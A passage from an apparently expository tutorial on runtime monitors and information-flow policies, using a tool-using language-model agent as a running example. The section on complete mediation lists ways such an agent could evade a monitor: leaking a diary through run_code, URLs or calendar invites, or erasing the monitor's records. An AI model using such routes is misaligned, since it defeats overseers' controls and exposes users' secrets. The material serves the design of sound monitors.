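| Eventually stop | no | yes | no |
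| Eventually stop, and never read a private file | no | no | no |

### Terminating targets and the 2002 model

Bauer and colleagues introduced edit automata in 2002 and considered only targets that eventually stop. They found that edit automata enforce only safety properties if the target can produce any finite sequence of events. This limit is stricter than the definition of renewal properties suggests. The definition restricts only infinite traces, so every property of finite traces is a renewal property, and edit automata might be expected to enforce every reasonable one.

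The difference comes from how enforcement is defined. The 2002 paper required a monitor to accept the events of a valid run in step with the target, so it could not withhold them and release them later. Ray's version of transparency has the same requirement. Ligatti and colleagues dropped the timing requirement, and almost all of the extra power depends on that change.

Bauer and colleagues prove the negative result for monitors that can insert events, and the argument extends easily to monitors that can suppress them. A monitor that cannot delay events has the same problem as a halting monitor whenever an event would make the trace invalid but repairable. If it allows the event, the trace may never be repaired. If it halts the run, suppresses the event or inserts another one, it interferes with a run that may have been about to become valid.

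The result changes if the monitor's design can use information about which traces the target can produce. Suppose the ledger program is modified to always emit a `stop` event before it ends. The monitor can then let every write pass immediately. If `stop` arrives after a write that has no log entry, the monitor inserts the entry before the run ends. If a program stops producing events but keeps running, a timeout signal can trigger the insertion instead. Bauer and colleagues use this method for the rule that a program must release a resource within ten steps, which a halting monitor cannot enforce. Their monitor releases the resource itself when the program reaches the limit or signals that it is about to stop.

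Suppression can also help in a restricted system. In another example from the 2002 paper, programs acquire a resource, use it at most twice and release it. After publishing a policy that allows two uses, the operator finds that the system can handle only one per program. A monitor can drop the second use and let the release through, whereas halting the program at its second use would leave the resource unreleased.

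### Events that a monitor cannot withhold or insert

A monitor can feign acceptance only if the target can carry on while its events have not really happened. Ligatti and colleagues state this as an assumption of their model, which requires the monitor to have the same computational capabilities as the system that receives its output. The assumption fails for email, because no reply will come unless the message really leaves the system. The monitor therefore cannot pretend to send a message, wait for the reply, check what the target does with it and then decide whether to send the message.

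Many tools that language-model agents use have outside effects of this kind. The rule that an email must follow every web search is a renewal property, so in theory an edit automaton can enforce it by withholding each search until the agent sends the email. But the agent needs the search results to write the email, and it can't get them while the automaton is withholding the request from the search engine.

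Whether a monitor can withhold a call may depend on what the agent does next, as well as on the tool. Suppose a log entry must follow every email. If the agent only emails a notice and then writes the log entry, the monitor can keep the notice in an outbox until the entry arrives. If the agent emails a colleague a question and needs the answer to write the entry, the same delay blocks the task. Changes to files are usually easier. A monitor could let an agent edit a copy of a folder and replace the original only once the series of edits obeys the policy.

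Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor also cannot withhold an action that may behave differently if it happens later. For example, if the monitor delays an agent's purchase of a train ticket until a log entry arrives, the price may go up or the seats may sell out in the meantime.

A monitor also cannot insert some events. Bauer and colleagues describe a fair exchange, in which two parties must give each other signed documents. Once the first party has handed over its document, the monitor may be unable to make the second party sign, and it cannot produce the signature itself without the second party's secret key. Similarly, when an agent needs the user's approval, its monitor can stop the agent from continuing without that approval but cannot supply it.

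If the monitor cannot delay any of the target's events, it has to pass valid events as they occur, as in the 2002 model. It can then enforce only safety properties on a target that might stop at any moment. Ligatti and colleagues proposed describing each system by the events a monitor cannot suppress and those it cannot insert, but their 2005 theorems treat all events alike.

### Why edit automata enforce only properties

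An edit automaton can respond in more ways than a halting monitor, but it has no more information to act on. Its state depends only on the events of the current run, so it always turns the same attempted trace into the same output, whatever the target might have done in other runs.

Any policy the automaton enforces is therefore a property. Let T(σ) be the automaton's output on the trace σ, and let V be the set of traces it leaves unchanged (T(σ) = σ). Suppose the automaton enforces, in the strict sense, a policy P on sets of traces.

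- If a set Σ satisfies P, transparency requires the automaton to leave every trace in Σ unchanged, so Σ is contained in V.
- If Σ is contained in V, the automaton outputs exactly the traces in Σ, and soundness requires this output to satisfy P. So Σ satisfies P.

Therefore Σ satisfies P exactly when every trace in Σ belongs to V. Whether a trace belongs to V depends on that trace alone, so P is, by definition, a property.

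An edit automaton cannot exactly enforce noninterference or the policy that cryptographic keys be uniformly distributed across runs, because neither is a property.

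## Which safety properties does a real monitor still fail to enforce?

In theory, a halting monitor can enforce any decidable safety property that the empty trace satisfies. The proof assumes that the monitor can stop every event, has all the time and memory it needs, and receives every relevant event under the right name. Edit automata also need a target program that keeps running without waiting for responses. Real systems often break one of these assumptions, which makes some simple safety properties unenforceable.

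### Events that a monitor cannot prevent

Suppose an agent answers a company's customers by email, and no customer may wait more than five minutes for a reply. This rule is a safety property because every violation has a bad prefix, which ends when the clock passes five minutes. But a monitor cannot enforce it, because halting the agent neither stops the clock nor produces the reply.

Schneider used an example of this kind to show that some safety properties cannot be enforced by any monitor. Under his rule, nobody may be denied a resource for more than a fixed number of seconds. An automaton for the rule needs an input symbol each time the clock advances, and no monitor can keep those symbols from arriving. If the limit is in execution steps of the target instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it, because halting the target also stops the count.

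*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) divides events into controllable ones, which the monitor can prevent by halting the target, and a set O of events that it can only observe. O includes clock ticks and many administrative changes, such as giving a user a new role, which most monitors cannot block. If an event in O breaks the policy, the monitor can detect the violation but cannot prevent it.

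"Enforceable Security Policies Revisited" compares two policies in a system that emits a `tick` for each unit of time. The login policy forbids any `login` for three units after a `fail`. The delivery policy requires a `deliver` within three units of each `request`. The monitor can observe `tick` and `fail` but can't prevent them.

A monitor can enforce the login policy by counting ticks after each failure and stopping any login that comes too early, but it cannot enforce the delivery policy. The trace `request`, `tick`, `tick`, `tick` is still valid, so there is no violation for the monitor to stop. A fourth tick breaks the policy, and the monitor cannot prevent it.

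To state the general condition, let U be the set of traces that can occur at all. In the example, U contains the infinite traces with infinitely many ticks, and their finite prefixes, because time never stops. Basin and colleagues strengthen the definition of safety as follows:

for every σ in U: if P̂(σ) is false, then σ has a finite prefix σ′ that does not end with an event in O, and P̂(τ) is false for every τ in U that begins with σ′.

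The bad prefix must therefore end with an event that the monitor could have stopped. (The definition also allows the empty prefix, but only for policies that no trace in U satisfies.) Provided that an algorithm can decide which finite traces belong to U, Basin and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce P̂ on U if and only if

1. P̂ meets this stronger definition,
2. an algorithm can decide, for every finite trace, whether it is a prefix of some trace in U that satisfies P̂, and
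3. P̂ is true of the empty trace.

If the monitor can prevent every event and U contains all traces, these conditions reduce to those Ligatti and colleagues gave for truncation automata.

The same problem can arise without a clock. In another of their examples, a system must respond to a failure by undoing its previous steps in reverse order before it does anything else. Suppose an agent has made a calendar entry and then booked a room when a tool reports an error. The agent cancels the room, but a second error arrives before it has deleted the calendar entry. The second error breaks the rule, and a monitor that can only observe errors could not have prevented it.

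A designer can check for such problems in advance. If the policy is a deterministic finite-state automaton, the designer looks for a state that can be reached without a violation and from which an event in O leads to rejection. For nondeterministic automata this check is PSPACE-complete, so the known algorithms can take exponential time. For policies that need a stack, as the undo rule does, no algorithm can decide enforceability in every case.

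Sometimes the designer can reword the rule so that only controllable events can violate it. The customer-service rule might become "the agent may not start other work while a customer has been waiting for more than four minutes". A monitor can enforce this version by blocking the agent's other tool calls, though the agent may still fail to reply.

Dividing events into two groups is coarse, because a monitor may be able to block a payment but not make one. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2015) replaces the two groups with a lattice that partially orders events by how much control the monitor has over them.

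### What a monitor can compute

Viswanathan pointed out that a monitor needs an algorithm to decide P̂ on finite traces, and showed that the safety properties with such an algorithm correspond to the *co-recursively enumerable* (coRE) properties of programs. A property is coRE if some procedure takes any program as input, halts if the program violates the property, and runs forever if it does not.

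Hamlen and colleagues reprove this result in their own model. To show that an enforceable policy is coRE, they describe a procedure that generates the program's finite traces on all possible inputs, one at a time, and tests each with P̂. If the program can violate the policy, the procedure eventually finds an invalid trace and stops. If it can't, the procedure runs forever without ever establishing that the program is safe.

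They use this class to compare monitors with static analysis and program rewriting. A static analysis must accept or reject a program in finite time before it runs, so it can enforce exactly the decidable properties of programs. A rewriter changes the program before it runs. The new program must always obey the policy, and it must be equivalent to the original if the original already obeyed it.

| Policy | Static analysis | Monitor | Rewriter |
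|---|---|---|---|
| The program stops within 100 steps | yes | yes | yes |
| The program never writes to the disk's boot sector | no | yes | yes |
| The program behaves as if a secret file did not exist | no | no | yes |
| The program stops on at least one input | no | no | no |

Predicting whether a program will ever write to the boot sector is as hard as predicting whether it will ever halt. A monitor avoids the prediction by waiting until the program attempts the write.

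The secret file is in a directory whose contents the program can list. Judging whether the program reacts to the file would require comparing what it does with what it would have done without the file. A rewriter avoids this comparison by changing the program so that every listing omits the file. A program that would have ignored the file behaves as before, and any other program can no longer react to it.

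The result in the last row depends on how equivalence is defined. Hamlen and colleagues prove it using a definition in which two programs are equivalent if they stop on the same inputs.

The monitor in their model receives the program's text with the first event, so it can carry out any static analysis as soon as the program starts. A monitor on an agent's tool calls does not have this text. If it observed each step, it could still halt a program after 100 steps, but it could not enforce a limit on the number of states in the program's design, which a static analysis can check.

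Even with the text, a monitor may detect a violation too late. Suppose a service lends a shared document to one agent at a time and cannot take it back. When an agent calls `release_document`, the service lends the document to the next agent. The policy allows an agent to call `release_document` only if it will never edit the document again.

To judge the call when it arrives, the monitor would have to predict everything the agent might do, which no algorithm can do for arbitrary programs. It could instead wait for an edit that follows a release. Hamlen and colleagues, who describe the same situation using programs and a generic resource, show that both tests reject the same programs, so the policy is coRE. But by the time the edit occurs, two agents may already be using the document. Hamlen and colleagues conclude that a monitor can actually enforce only the coRE policies that a rewriter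 can also enforce, because the definition of rewriting requires the final behavior to obey the policy.

### How much a monitor has to remember

To enforce some safety properties, a monitor needs memory that grows throughout the run. Schneider gives the example of a variable whose value must always equal the sum of all its earlier values. Similarly, to stop an agent from sending the same message twice, the monitor has to keep some record of every message. Schneider nevertheless expects practical policies to need only modest storage, like those in use when he wrote.

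It also matters what the monitor stores. Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, studies monitors that remember which events have occurred but not their order. The state of his *shallow history automaton* is the finite set H of events it has allowed so far. When it allows an event a, it moves to

δ(H, a) = H ∪ {a}.

The designer chooses only the pairs (H, a) for which δ is defined. If the target attempts an event for which δ is undefined, the monitor halts the target.

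This is enough for "No Send after FileRead". Let δ(H, a) be defined except when a is a `send_email` and H contains a `read_private_file`. If the agent searches, emails and then reads the diary, H contains only the search when the agent sends the email, so the monitor allows it. If the agent reads the diary first, H contains the read when the agent tries to send the email, so the monitor halts the agent. The rule concerns order, but the monitor does not have to store the order of events, because everything in H came before the event it is checking. A single bit recording whether the agent has read a private file would be enough.

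Fong shows that the Chinese Wall policy and one-out-of-k authorization both fit this model. One-out-of-k authorization sorts programs into classes by what they do. For example, a browser may connect to the network and an editor may open the user's files, but neither may do both. Once a program has opened a connection, it counts as a browser and can no longer read those files. A similar rule could let the three-tool agent search the web or read private files, but not both.

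Other rules about order need more than H, the set of past events. Suppose the agent may send an email only if the user has approved the draft since its last edit. The agent may send after `edit_draft` and then `approve`, but not after `approve` and then `edit_draft`. H is the same in both cases, so a shallow history automaton must allow both emails or neither. Fong proves the general result with a policy that permits only abcd, badc and their prefixes. To permit these sequences, the automaton has to allow c after ab and d after ba. H contains a and b in both cases, so the automaton allows either event in each case and also accepts abdc and bacd.

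A security automaton can enforce the approval rule with only two states, one for "approved since the last edit" and one for everything else. The shallow history automaton may store far more than this, but it does not record whether approval came after the last edit.

### Targets that wait for an answer

An edit automaton can withhold a web search until the agent sends an email, but the agent may need the search results to write the email. *A Theory of Runtime Enforcement, with Results* (Ligatti and Reddy, 2010) addresses this with a model in which monitors handle both actions and their results. Ligatti and Reddy note that the earlier edit automata model cannot represent a program that reads an input and prints it, because what the program prints depends on the result of the read, and the model doesn't include the results of actions.

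Their *mandatory results automaton* sits between the target and the system that carries out its actions. Actions come in from the target and results come in from the system. The automaton sends actions out to the system and results out to the target. Its transition function is

δ : Q × E → Q × E,

where E contains both actions and results. Given its current state and the event that has just come in, the automaton returns a new state and exactly one event to send out.

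This closely matches a gateway between an agent and its tools. When the agent calls a tool, the gateway can forward the call, call a different tool first, or answer the agent itself, for instance with a refusal. Ligatti and Reddy give the example of a monitor that asks the user to confirm before a program shuts down the computer. The same design works for an agent's payments:

| Event that comes in | Event that goes out |
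|---|---|
| The agent calls `pay("hotel", 200)` | The gateway asks the user to approve the payment |
| The user agrees | The gateway sends `pay("hotel", 200)` to the payment service |
| The service returns a receipt | The gateway passes the receipt to the agent |

If the user says no, the gateway returns a refusal to the agent instead. An edit automaton cannot represent this exchange because its input contains only the target's actions, not the user's answer.

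A mandatory results automaton can also change a result before the target program receives it. For example, when a program asks for a directory listing and the system returns `foo.txt` and `.hidden`, the automaton can pass on only `foo.txt`. This resembles what the rewriter did for the secret file, but leaves the program unchanged. The automaton doesn't have to judge how the program would have behaved in another run, because it enforces a property of single traces, that every listing the program receives omits `.hidden`. This keeps the file secret if the listing is the only way the program could learn of it.

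Mandatory results automata are more powerful than truncation automata but less powerful than edit automata. An edit automaton can look at any number of later events before deciding what to do with the current one. A gateway has to respond to each call before the agent will make the next, so it can hold a call back only by giving the agent some other answer. For a web search, it would have to invent the results.

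*Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model* (Reddy, 2009) shows that monitors of this kind can enforce all safety policies and some others, including a few nontrivial liveness policies. The directory filter suggests how they can enforce more than safety. Its policy rejects a trace that ends after a listing request has come in but before the automaton has forwarded it. Forwarding the request makes the trace valid, and the automaton can always do this without waiting for the target. Policies in this model can therefore specify what the monitor must do with each event, so Ligatti and Reddy don't need transparency as a separate requirement.

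The model assumes that the target waits after every action, so it doesn't quite fit an agent that makes several calls before reading any results. Ligatti and Reddy leave open a model between theirs and edit automata, in which the monitor would have to work out whether the target is waiting, and for which result.

### Events that bypass the monitor or go by the wrong name

Hamlen and colleagues distinguish two reasons a mechanism may fail to enforce a policy. If it lacks the computing power to evaluate the events it observes, a more powerful mechanism might succeed. If the critical events are not observable, no mechanism can enforce the policy.

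A monitor can't enforce a policy on events that bypass it. Complete mediation prevents this problem by requiring every relevant event to pass through the monitor. Suppose the agent has a `run_code` tool on a machine with internet access. It can write a program that sends the diary to a stranger, and the monitor will observe one `run_code` call and no `send_email`. To prevent this, the administrator has to disconnect the machine from the internet or route its traffic through the monitor, since a better rule about `send_email` would not help.

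The monitor must also be isolated from the target, as Schneider requires. If a monitor recorded "file read" in a folder that the agent's tools can edit, the agent could read the diary, erase the record and send the email. Any component that decides which events reach the monitor must be protected too. Schneider warns that if hardware forwards only the events that would change the automaton's state, a target that corrupts this filter can evade the monitor. A gateway's list of tools exempt from checking needs the same protection.

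A monitor that meets both requirements can still enforce the wrong rule if its author has classed events incorrectly. Schneider warns of "many ways to send messages", and search queries are only one of them. An agent could also put part of the diary in the address of a web page it fetches, or in a calendar invitation to a stranger. It could read the diary without `read_private_file` if another tool searches the disk and returns excerpts. If the policy's author overlooks one of these routes, the proof of soundness still holds for "No Send after FileRead" as written, but the agent can still leak the diary.

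Schneider recommends testing a written policy much as one would test software, by deriving its consequences and trying it on scenarios. The policy's author still needs to understand the target in detail to find all the ways it can send a message. Watching the target more closely can help, but it adds overhead. A monitor that checked every machine instruction would miss very little but would slow the target badly. Checking system calls adds little overhead because the hardware already interrupts the program at each one.

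A policy author who is unsure about a tool can class all its calls as sends. If every `search_web` call counts as a send, the monitor blocks all searches after the agent has read the diary. This prevents secrets from leaving in a query, but it also prevents the agent from looking up a train. A predicate that inspects the query could allow the train search, but it would also have to detect a diary entry that the agent has reworded.

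## Why can noninterference not be judged from one run?

A monitor that receives the full text of every message an agent sends still cannot tell from one run whether a message reveals a secret. Suppose the agent reads the user's diary and then writes "Friday is no good" to a stranger. It may have taken the answer from the diary, or it may give every stranger the same answer. The events are identical in both cases, and telling them apart would require another run with a different diary.

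### High and low

Researchers who study information flow call data and events *high* if they are secret and *low* if an outsider may see them. In the example, the diary's contents are high and an email to a stranger is low. The terms come from systems whose users have different security clearances, such as "secret" and "unclassified".

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, introduced noninterference for such systems. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing its members do affects what the other group can see. Goguen and Meseguer model the system as a state machine. Users issue commands, each command may change the state, and an output function determines what each user sees in each state. Let w be a sequence of commands, each paired with the user who issued it, and let

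- out(u, w) be what user u sees after the system has carried out w from its initial state, and
- purge(G, w) be the sequence w without the commands of the users in group G.

Group G does not interfere with group G′ when

out(u, w) = out(u, purge(G, w)) for every sequence w and every user u in G′.

For secrecy, G contains the high users and G′ the low users. Suppose a high user creates a file called `plans`, and a low user then tries to create a file with the same name. Without the high user's command, the low user's attempt would have succeeded, so it must succeed in the actual run too. If the low user instead got an error because the name was taken, they would learn that a high user has a file called `plans`.

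The same formula can express integrity if G contains the people whose influence is unwelcome. McLean's *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (1994) gives the example of requiring that low inputs not affect what high users see. Similarly, a user might want text on a stranger's web page never to affect whom the agent pays.

For a program that takes all its inputs at the start and then produces a result, the definition becomes simpler. Any two runs with the same low inputs must give the same low result, whatever their high inputs were. Incer, Benveniste and colleagues (2021), in *Hypercontracts*, write this condition for a set M of runs as

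for all σ and σ′ in M: if L₀(σ) = L₀(σ′), then L_f(σ) = L_f(σ′),

where L₀ is the low part of the program's memory at the start and L_f is the low part at the end. Both this formula and Goguen and Meseguer's compare two runs.

### Three programs and one secret bit

A small example shows that noninterference, which is defined by comparing two runs, is not equivalent to any test of single runs. Let h be a secret bit, and consider programs that read h and produce one public output. We write each run as a pair (h, output).

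| Program | Run when h = 0 | Run when h = 1 | Secure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: always output 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | yes |
| B: always output 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | yes |
| C: output h | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | no |

A and B are secure because their output is the same whatever h is. C gives the secret away completely.

Let P̂ be any test of single runs that passes every secure program. It must accept (0, 0), because that is a run of A, and (1, 1), because that is a run of B. But C has no other runs, so P̂ passes C as well. Therefore no test of single runs can pass A and B but reject C, so noninterference is not a property.

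The proof assumes no limit on the test's computing power or memory, so a better algorithm would not help. A and B together produce all four possible runs, so the only test that passes both programs accepts every run, and therefore every program, including one that always outputs the opposite of h.

The result goes back to McLean, who credits James Gray with pointing it out. McLean starts from a system that can produce every possible trace. It is secure in the sense that any low behavior can occur with any high behavior, so an outsider learns nothing. He then keeps only the traces in which each high input reappears as the next low output. This smaller system is insecure, even though all its traces are traces of the secure one. Since every subset of a set of traces that satisfies a property also satisfies that property, secrecy of this kind cannot be a property. Zakinthinos and Lee later gave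 another proof.

A single run can still be strong evidence of a leak when the secret is long. If an email to a stranger contains two hundred words of the diary verbatim, coincidence is a very unlikely explanation. McLean mentions that this could be made precise with Kolmogorov complexity, which measures a text by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A trace would count as secure if knowing its low events did not help to work out its high inputs. He objects that this would sacrifice the relative simplicity of the definitions he studies. This definition also cannot settle the one-bit case, because the run (0, 0) of the harmless program A looks exactly like a leak.

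### What this means for a monitor

Schneider used McLean's result to rule out exact enforcement of information-flow policies. The three programs show what goes wrong when a monitor attempts it.

Suppose a monitor turns each attempted run σ into a run T(σ). If the monitor is transparent, it leaves the runs of A and B unchanged because both programs are secure, so T(0, 0) = (0, 0) and T(1, 1) = (1, 1). But then C still outputs h under this monitor, so the monitor is not sound. A sound monitor must therefore change at least one run of A or B, which means it cannot be transparent.

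The same holds for an edit automaton, whose output also depends only on the current run. For example, replacing every output with 0 makes C secure and leaves A unchanged, but it changes all of B's outputs. Loosening transparency does not help either if equivalent runs must still have the same secret and the same public output.

It is fair to judge the monitor on three programs at once because an execution monitor cannot determine which program it is watching. If it had that information in advance, it could leave A and B alone and replace only C's output. Instead, it has to enforce a stricter policy, such as "No Send after FileRead".

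### Policies that relate several runs

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, developed a general theory of policies that depend on more than one run. They represent a system as a non-empty set T of infinite traces, where a run that ends repeats its last state forever. A *hyperproperty* **H** is a set of such sets, and

T satisfies **H** if and only if T is a member of **H**.

The members of the hyperproperty **H** are the systems that the policy allows. This definition is as general as Schneider's earlier one, in which a security policy is a predicate on sets of traces, because **H** contains exactly the sets for which the predicate is true. An ordinary property P corresponds to the hyperproperty whose members are all the subsets of P.

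Some hyperproperties do not concern secrets. For example, a service agreement may require that the mean response time over all runs be less than one second. A run with a ten-second delay may be acceptable if such runs are rare, so judging it requires knowing about the other runs. Clarkson and Schneider report that every information-flow policy they examined was a hyperproperty and not a property. They do not claim this for all such policies, because researchers have not agreed on what counts as an information-flow policy.

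Their main example of a strict policy is *observational determinism*, in a version due to Zdancewic and Myers:

**OD** = { T : for all t and t′ in T, if t[0] =_L t′[0], then t ≈_L t′ }.

Here t[0] is the first state of t, =_L means that two states look the same to a low observer, and ≈_L means the same for whole traces. The system may make random choices internally, but it must look deterministic to a low observer. Program C fails this requirement because its two runs start in states that differ only in h and then produce different outputs.

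The formula compares only runs in T, so T has to include every combination of inputs that can arise. This matters in an example from Incer and colleagues, a component with a public input, a secret input and only two runs. Both inputs and the output are 1 in one run and 0 in the other. They describe this as a leak, because the output always equals the secret. But their own two-run formula accepts the component, since the two runs start with different public inputs and there is no pair to compare. The output also equals the public input. An outsider can infer the secret only because the component never runs with a public input of 1 and a secret of 0, or the reverse.

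Complete noninterference is often too strict, because some leaks are intended. A login page, for example, has to reveal whether a password is correct. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) handles this by comparing only pairs of runs in which the password check gives the same result. For the agent, one could compare only pairs of runs in which the diary gives the same answer about Friday. The agent may then tell a stranger that the user is busy that day, but nothing else in the diary may influence the message.

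### How many runs show a violation?

A violation of a safety property always shows in one finite trace. Clarkson and Schneider generalize this by replacing the finite trace with a finite set M of finite traces, which one could collect by running the system several times. They write M ≤ T when every trace in M is a prefix of some trace in T. A hyperproperty **S** is *hypersafety* if

for every T not in **S**: there is a finite set M of finite traces such that M ≤ T, and no T′ with M ≤ T′ is in **S**.

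Once someone has observed the traces in M, neither extending them nor adding other traces can make the system satisfy **S**. If every violation of **S** can be shown by such a set of at most k traces, **S** is a *k-safety* hyperproperty. The 1-safety hyperproperties are the ordinary safety properties.

Observational determinism is a 2-safety property. If a system violates it, two of its runs start in states that look the same to a low observer and later become distinguishable. M is this pair of runs, each cut off at the point where the difference has appeared. For program C, M consists of (0, 0) and (1, 1). These two runs show that the output depends on the secret, whatever other runs C might have. One run is not enough, since (0, 0) could have come from A and (1, 1) from B.

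For some policies, even two runs are not enough to show a violation. Suppose a system splits an encryption key into k shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it. If each run outputs one share, fewer than k runs cannot reveal the key, so the policy that the system must not output all k shares across its runs is k-safety. Clarkson and Schneider also consider a system that can split a secret into any number of shares and must never output a complete set. That policy is hypersafety, but it is not k-safety for any fixed k, because a violation may involve arbitrarily many shares.

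A limit on how much a program leaks cannot be judged from one run either. Clarkson and colleagues consider a deterministic program whose secret is equally likely to take any of its values, and an attacker who gets one guess at it. The program leaks at most n bits if no group of 2ⁿ + 1 runs shares the same low input while every run in the group looks different to the attacker. A violation therefore takes two distinguishable runs for n = 0, as before, and three for n = 1. Program C meets the one-bit limit because it has only two distinguishable outputs.

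Knowing k helps with enforcement because a mechanism that can observe k runs together can treat a k-safety policy as an ordinary safety property of the combined runs.

### When removing runs breaks the policy

Observational determinism rejects any system whose public output varies by chance, even when the variation has nothing to do with secrets, as when a scheduler decides which of two tasks runs first. Several definitions of noninterference therefore allow public output to vary, provided that secret inputs do not affect which outputs are possible.

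Goguen and Meseguer's test does not carry over directly to nondeterministic systems. Suppose a program outputs its secret bit if it receives one, and otherwise outputs either 0 or 1. If the secret input is deleted from any run, the program could still have produced the same low output, so it passes the test even though it reveals every secret it receives. The original definition avoids this problem by requiring a deterministic system, which has only one possible output when there is no high input. McLean makes the same criticism of *noninference*, a related policy that deletes high outputs as well as high inputs, because it still allows an inserted high input to change the low output.

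*Generalized noninterference*, which McLean attributes to Daryl McCullough, compares high inputs with each other as well as with their absence. In Clarkson and Schneider's notation, slightly simplified, it is

**GNI** = { T : for all t₁ and t₂ in T, there is a t₃ in T with high_in(t₃) = high_in(t₁) and low(t₃) = low(t₂) },

where high_in(t) is the sequence of high inputs in t and low(t) is the sequence of its low inputs and outputs. Whatever an outsider observes in one run must also be possible with the high inputs of any other run. Program C fails this test. If t₁ is (0, 0) and t₂ is (1, 1), then t₃ would have to be (0, 1), and C never outputs 1 when the secret is 0.

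Clarkson and Schneider describe a system, here called program D, that arbitrarily chooses whether to output 0, 1 or the secret bit. It can produce either output whatever the secret is, so all four combinations of secret and output are possible runs.

| Program | Runs | Observational determinism | Generalized noninterference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: always output 0 | (0, 0), (1, 0) | yes | yes |
| B: always output 1 | (0, 1), (1, 1) | yes | yes |
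| C: output h | (0, 0), (1, 1) | no | no |
| D: output 0, 1 or h | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) | no | yes |

Both definitions accept A and B and reject C, so the three-program proof works with either. McLean's argument works only with a definition that also accepts D, a small version of his system of all traces.

Suppose a programmer settles D's arbitrary choice by always outputting the secret. This removes the runs (0, 1) and (1, 0), leaving program C. The programmer has only removed behaviors, which software engineers call *refinement*. Refinement is a standard way to turn a specification into a program, and it preserves every ordinary property. But here it does not preserve generalized noninterference, which D satisfies and C does not. The removed runs protected the secret because they allowed an outsider to see either output for either value of h.

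A monitor can cause a leak in the same way. Suppose an agent answers every stranger's question about Friday with "free" or "busy" at random, regardless of the diary, so its answers reveal nothing. An administrator then adds a monitor that blocks any email that contradicts the diary. "No email contradicts the diary" is a safety property, and the monitor may enforce it perfectly. But every answer that gets through is now true, so any stranger who receives one learns what the diary says about Friday.

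This also explains why generalized noninterference is not hypersafety, and therefore not k-safety for any k. If a system T satisfies a hypersafety policy, so does every non-empty subset T′ of T. If T′ violated the policy, there would be a set M of finite traces with M ≤ T′ that no system in the policy can produce. Since every trace in T′ is also in T, M ≤ T would hold as well, and T would violate the policy too. But D satisfies generalized noninterference and its subset C does not.

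C fails because it lacks certain runs, and no finite number of tests can show that they are missing. A tester who has observed (0, 0) and (1, 1) many times cannot rule out that the system is D and that (0, 1) will appear next. Clarkson and Schneider prove that generalized noninterference is the counterpart of a liveness property, since adding the missing runs can always make a finite set of observations satisfy it.

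In the temporal logic that Clarkson and colleagues designed for such policies, the quantifiers at the start of a formula show what is needed to refute it. Observational determinism starts with "for all runs t and t′", so one pair of runs can refute it. Generalized noninterference starts with "for all t₁ and t₂ there exists t₃", so refuting it requires showing that some t₁ and t₂ have no matching t₃.

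Generalized noninterference also does not depend on how likely each run is. If D makes each of its three choices with equal probability, its output equals the secret two thirds of the time, so an outsider who sees a 1 has good reason to guess that h is 1. *Probabilistic noninterference* rules this out by requiring each low observation to have the same probability for every value of the secret. D fails because it outputs 1 with probability 2/3 when h is 1 and with probability 1/3 when h is 0. The random agent passes if it chooses "free" with the same probability whatever the diary contains.

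### Can halting reveal the secret?

A monitor could halt any program that is about to output 1. An outsider would then see either a 0 or nothing. Program C would output 0 when the secret is 0 and nothing when the secret is 1. Whether this violates noninterference depends on the definition used.

Zdancewic and Myers treat two runs as indistinguishable if a low observer's view of one is the beginning of the view of the other. A silent run's view is the beginning of every view, so their version of observational determinism accepts C under the monitor. Researchers call such a definition *termination insensitive*. It suits an outsider who cannot tell whether a silent program has stopped or is slow. But an outsider who knows that C normally answers within a second can conclude after a minute of silence that h is 1.

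A *termination-sensitive* definition does not allow this. Clarkson and Schneider state both versions for programs that either end in some final state or run forever. Take two runs that look the same to a low observer at the start:

- The termination-insensitive version requires the final states to look the same if both runs end, and requires nothing if either runs forever.
- The termination-sensitive version requires that both runs end in states that look the same, or that both run forever.

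A program that loops forever when h is 1 and stops when h is 0 satisfies the insensitive version and violates the sensitive one.

Termination-insensitive noninterference is hypersafety for these programs, since two runs that end differently are a finite violation. The stricter, termination-sensitive definition is harder to check because it is not hypersafety. If one run has ended and the other is still going, the second may yet end in the same way, so no finite observation of the two proves a violation.

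If the outsider receives an error message whenever the monitor halts a run, the message is itself a low event. C then produces a 0 in one run and an error in the other, and even the termination-insensitive definition rejects this pair. A monitor that silently blocks every output avoids this problem, because the outsider sees nothing in any run, but it disturbs both A and B.

A program can also leak a secret through its running time. Clarkson and colleagues give the example of a program that subtracts 1 from a secret number until it reaches 0. None of its output depends on the secret, and it satisfies observational determinism. But it takes longer when the number is larger, so anyone who can time the program learns roughly what the number was. To rule this out, the policy must count the passing of time among the low events.

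## Can a mechanism enforce noninterference by comparing several runs?

Program C outputs its secret bit. One run of C looks like a run of a harmless program, but two runs with different secrets reveal the leak because their public outputs differ. A mechanism that can run the target more than once therefore has evidence that an execution monitor lacks. It still has to choose which secret to give the extra copy and decide what to do when the outputs differ.

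### Two runs as one

The basic technique, *self-composition*, runs two copies of a program side by side and treats each pair of runs as a single run of a larger program. A policy that compares two runs of the original program then becomes an ordinary condition on one run of the larger program.

Clarkson and Schneider extend this to k copies. Let Tᵏ be the system whose traces each consist of k traces of T, aligned step by step. Their Theorem 2 says that for every k-safety hyperproperty **K** there is a safety property P̂ such that, for every system T,

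T satisfies **K** ⇔ P̂(σ) is true for every σ in Tᵏ.

For program C, **K** is noninterference and k is 2. C has two runs, which we write as (secret, output), so C² has four:

| First copy | Second copy | Same public output? |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | yes |
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | no |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | no |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | yes |

The safety property is "the two copies never produce different public outputs", and two of the four traces violate it. (If the program also had low inputs, the property would apply only while the copies received the same ones.)

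To prove the theorem, suppose T violates **K**. Then some set of at most k finite traces is enough to show the violation. If there are fewer than k, we repeat one of them, and we extend the shorter ones until all have the same length. The k traces, aligned step by step, form a finite prefix of a trace in Tᵏ. Let P̂ forbid every such prefix. Conversely, any trace in Tᵏ that starts with a forbidden prefix splits into k traces of T, which together show that T violates **K**.

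This is useful for checking a program before it runs, because existing tools for safety properties can then check noninterference too. But the system to check is larger. If one copy has n states, two copies together have up to n².

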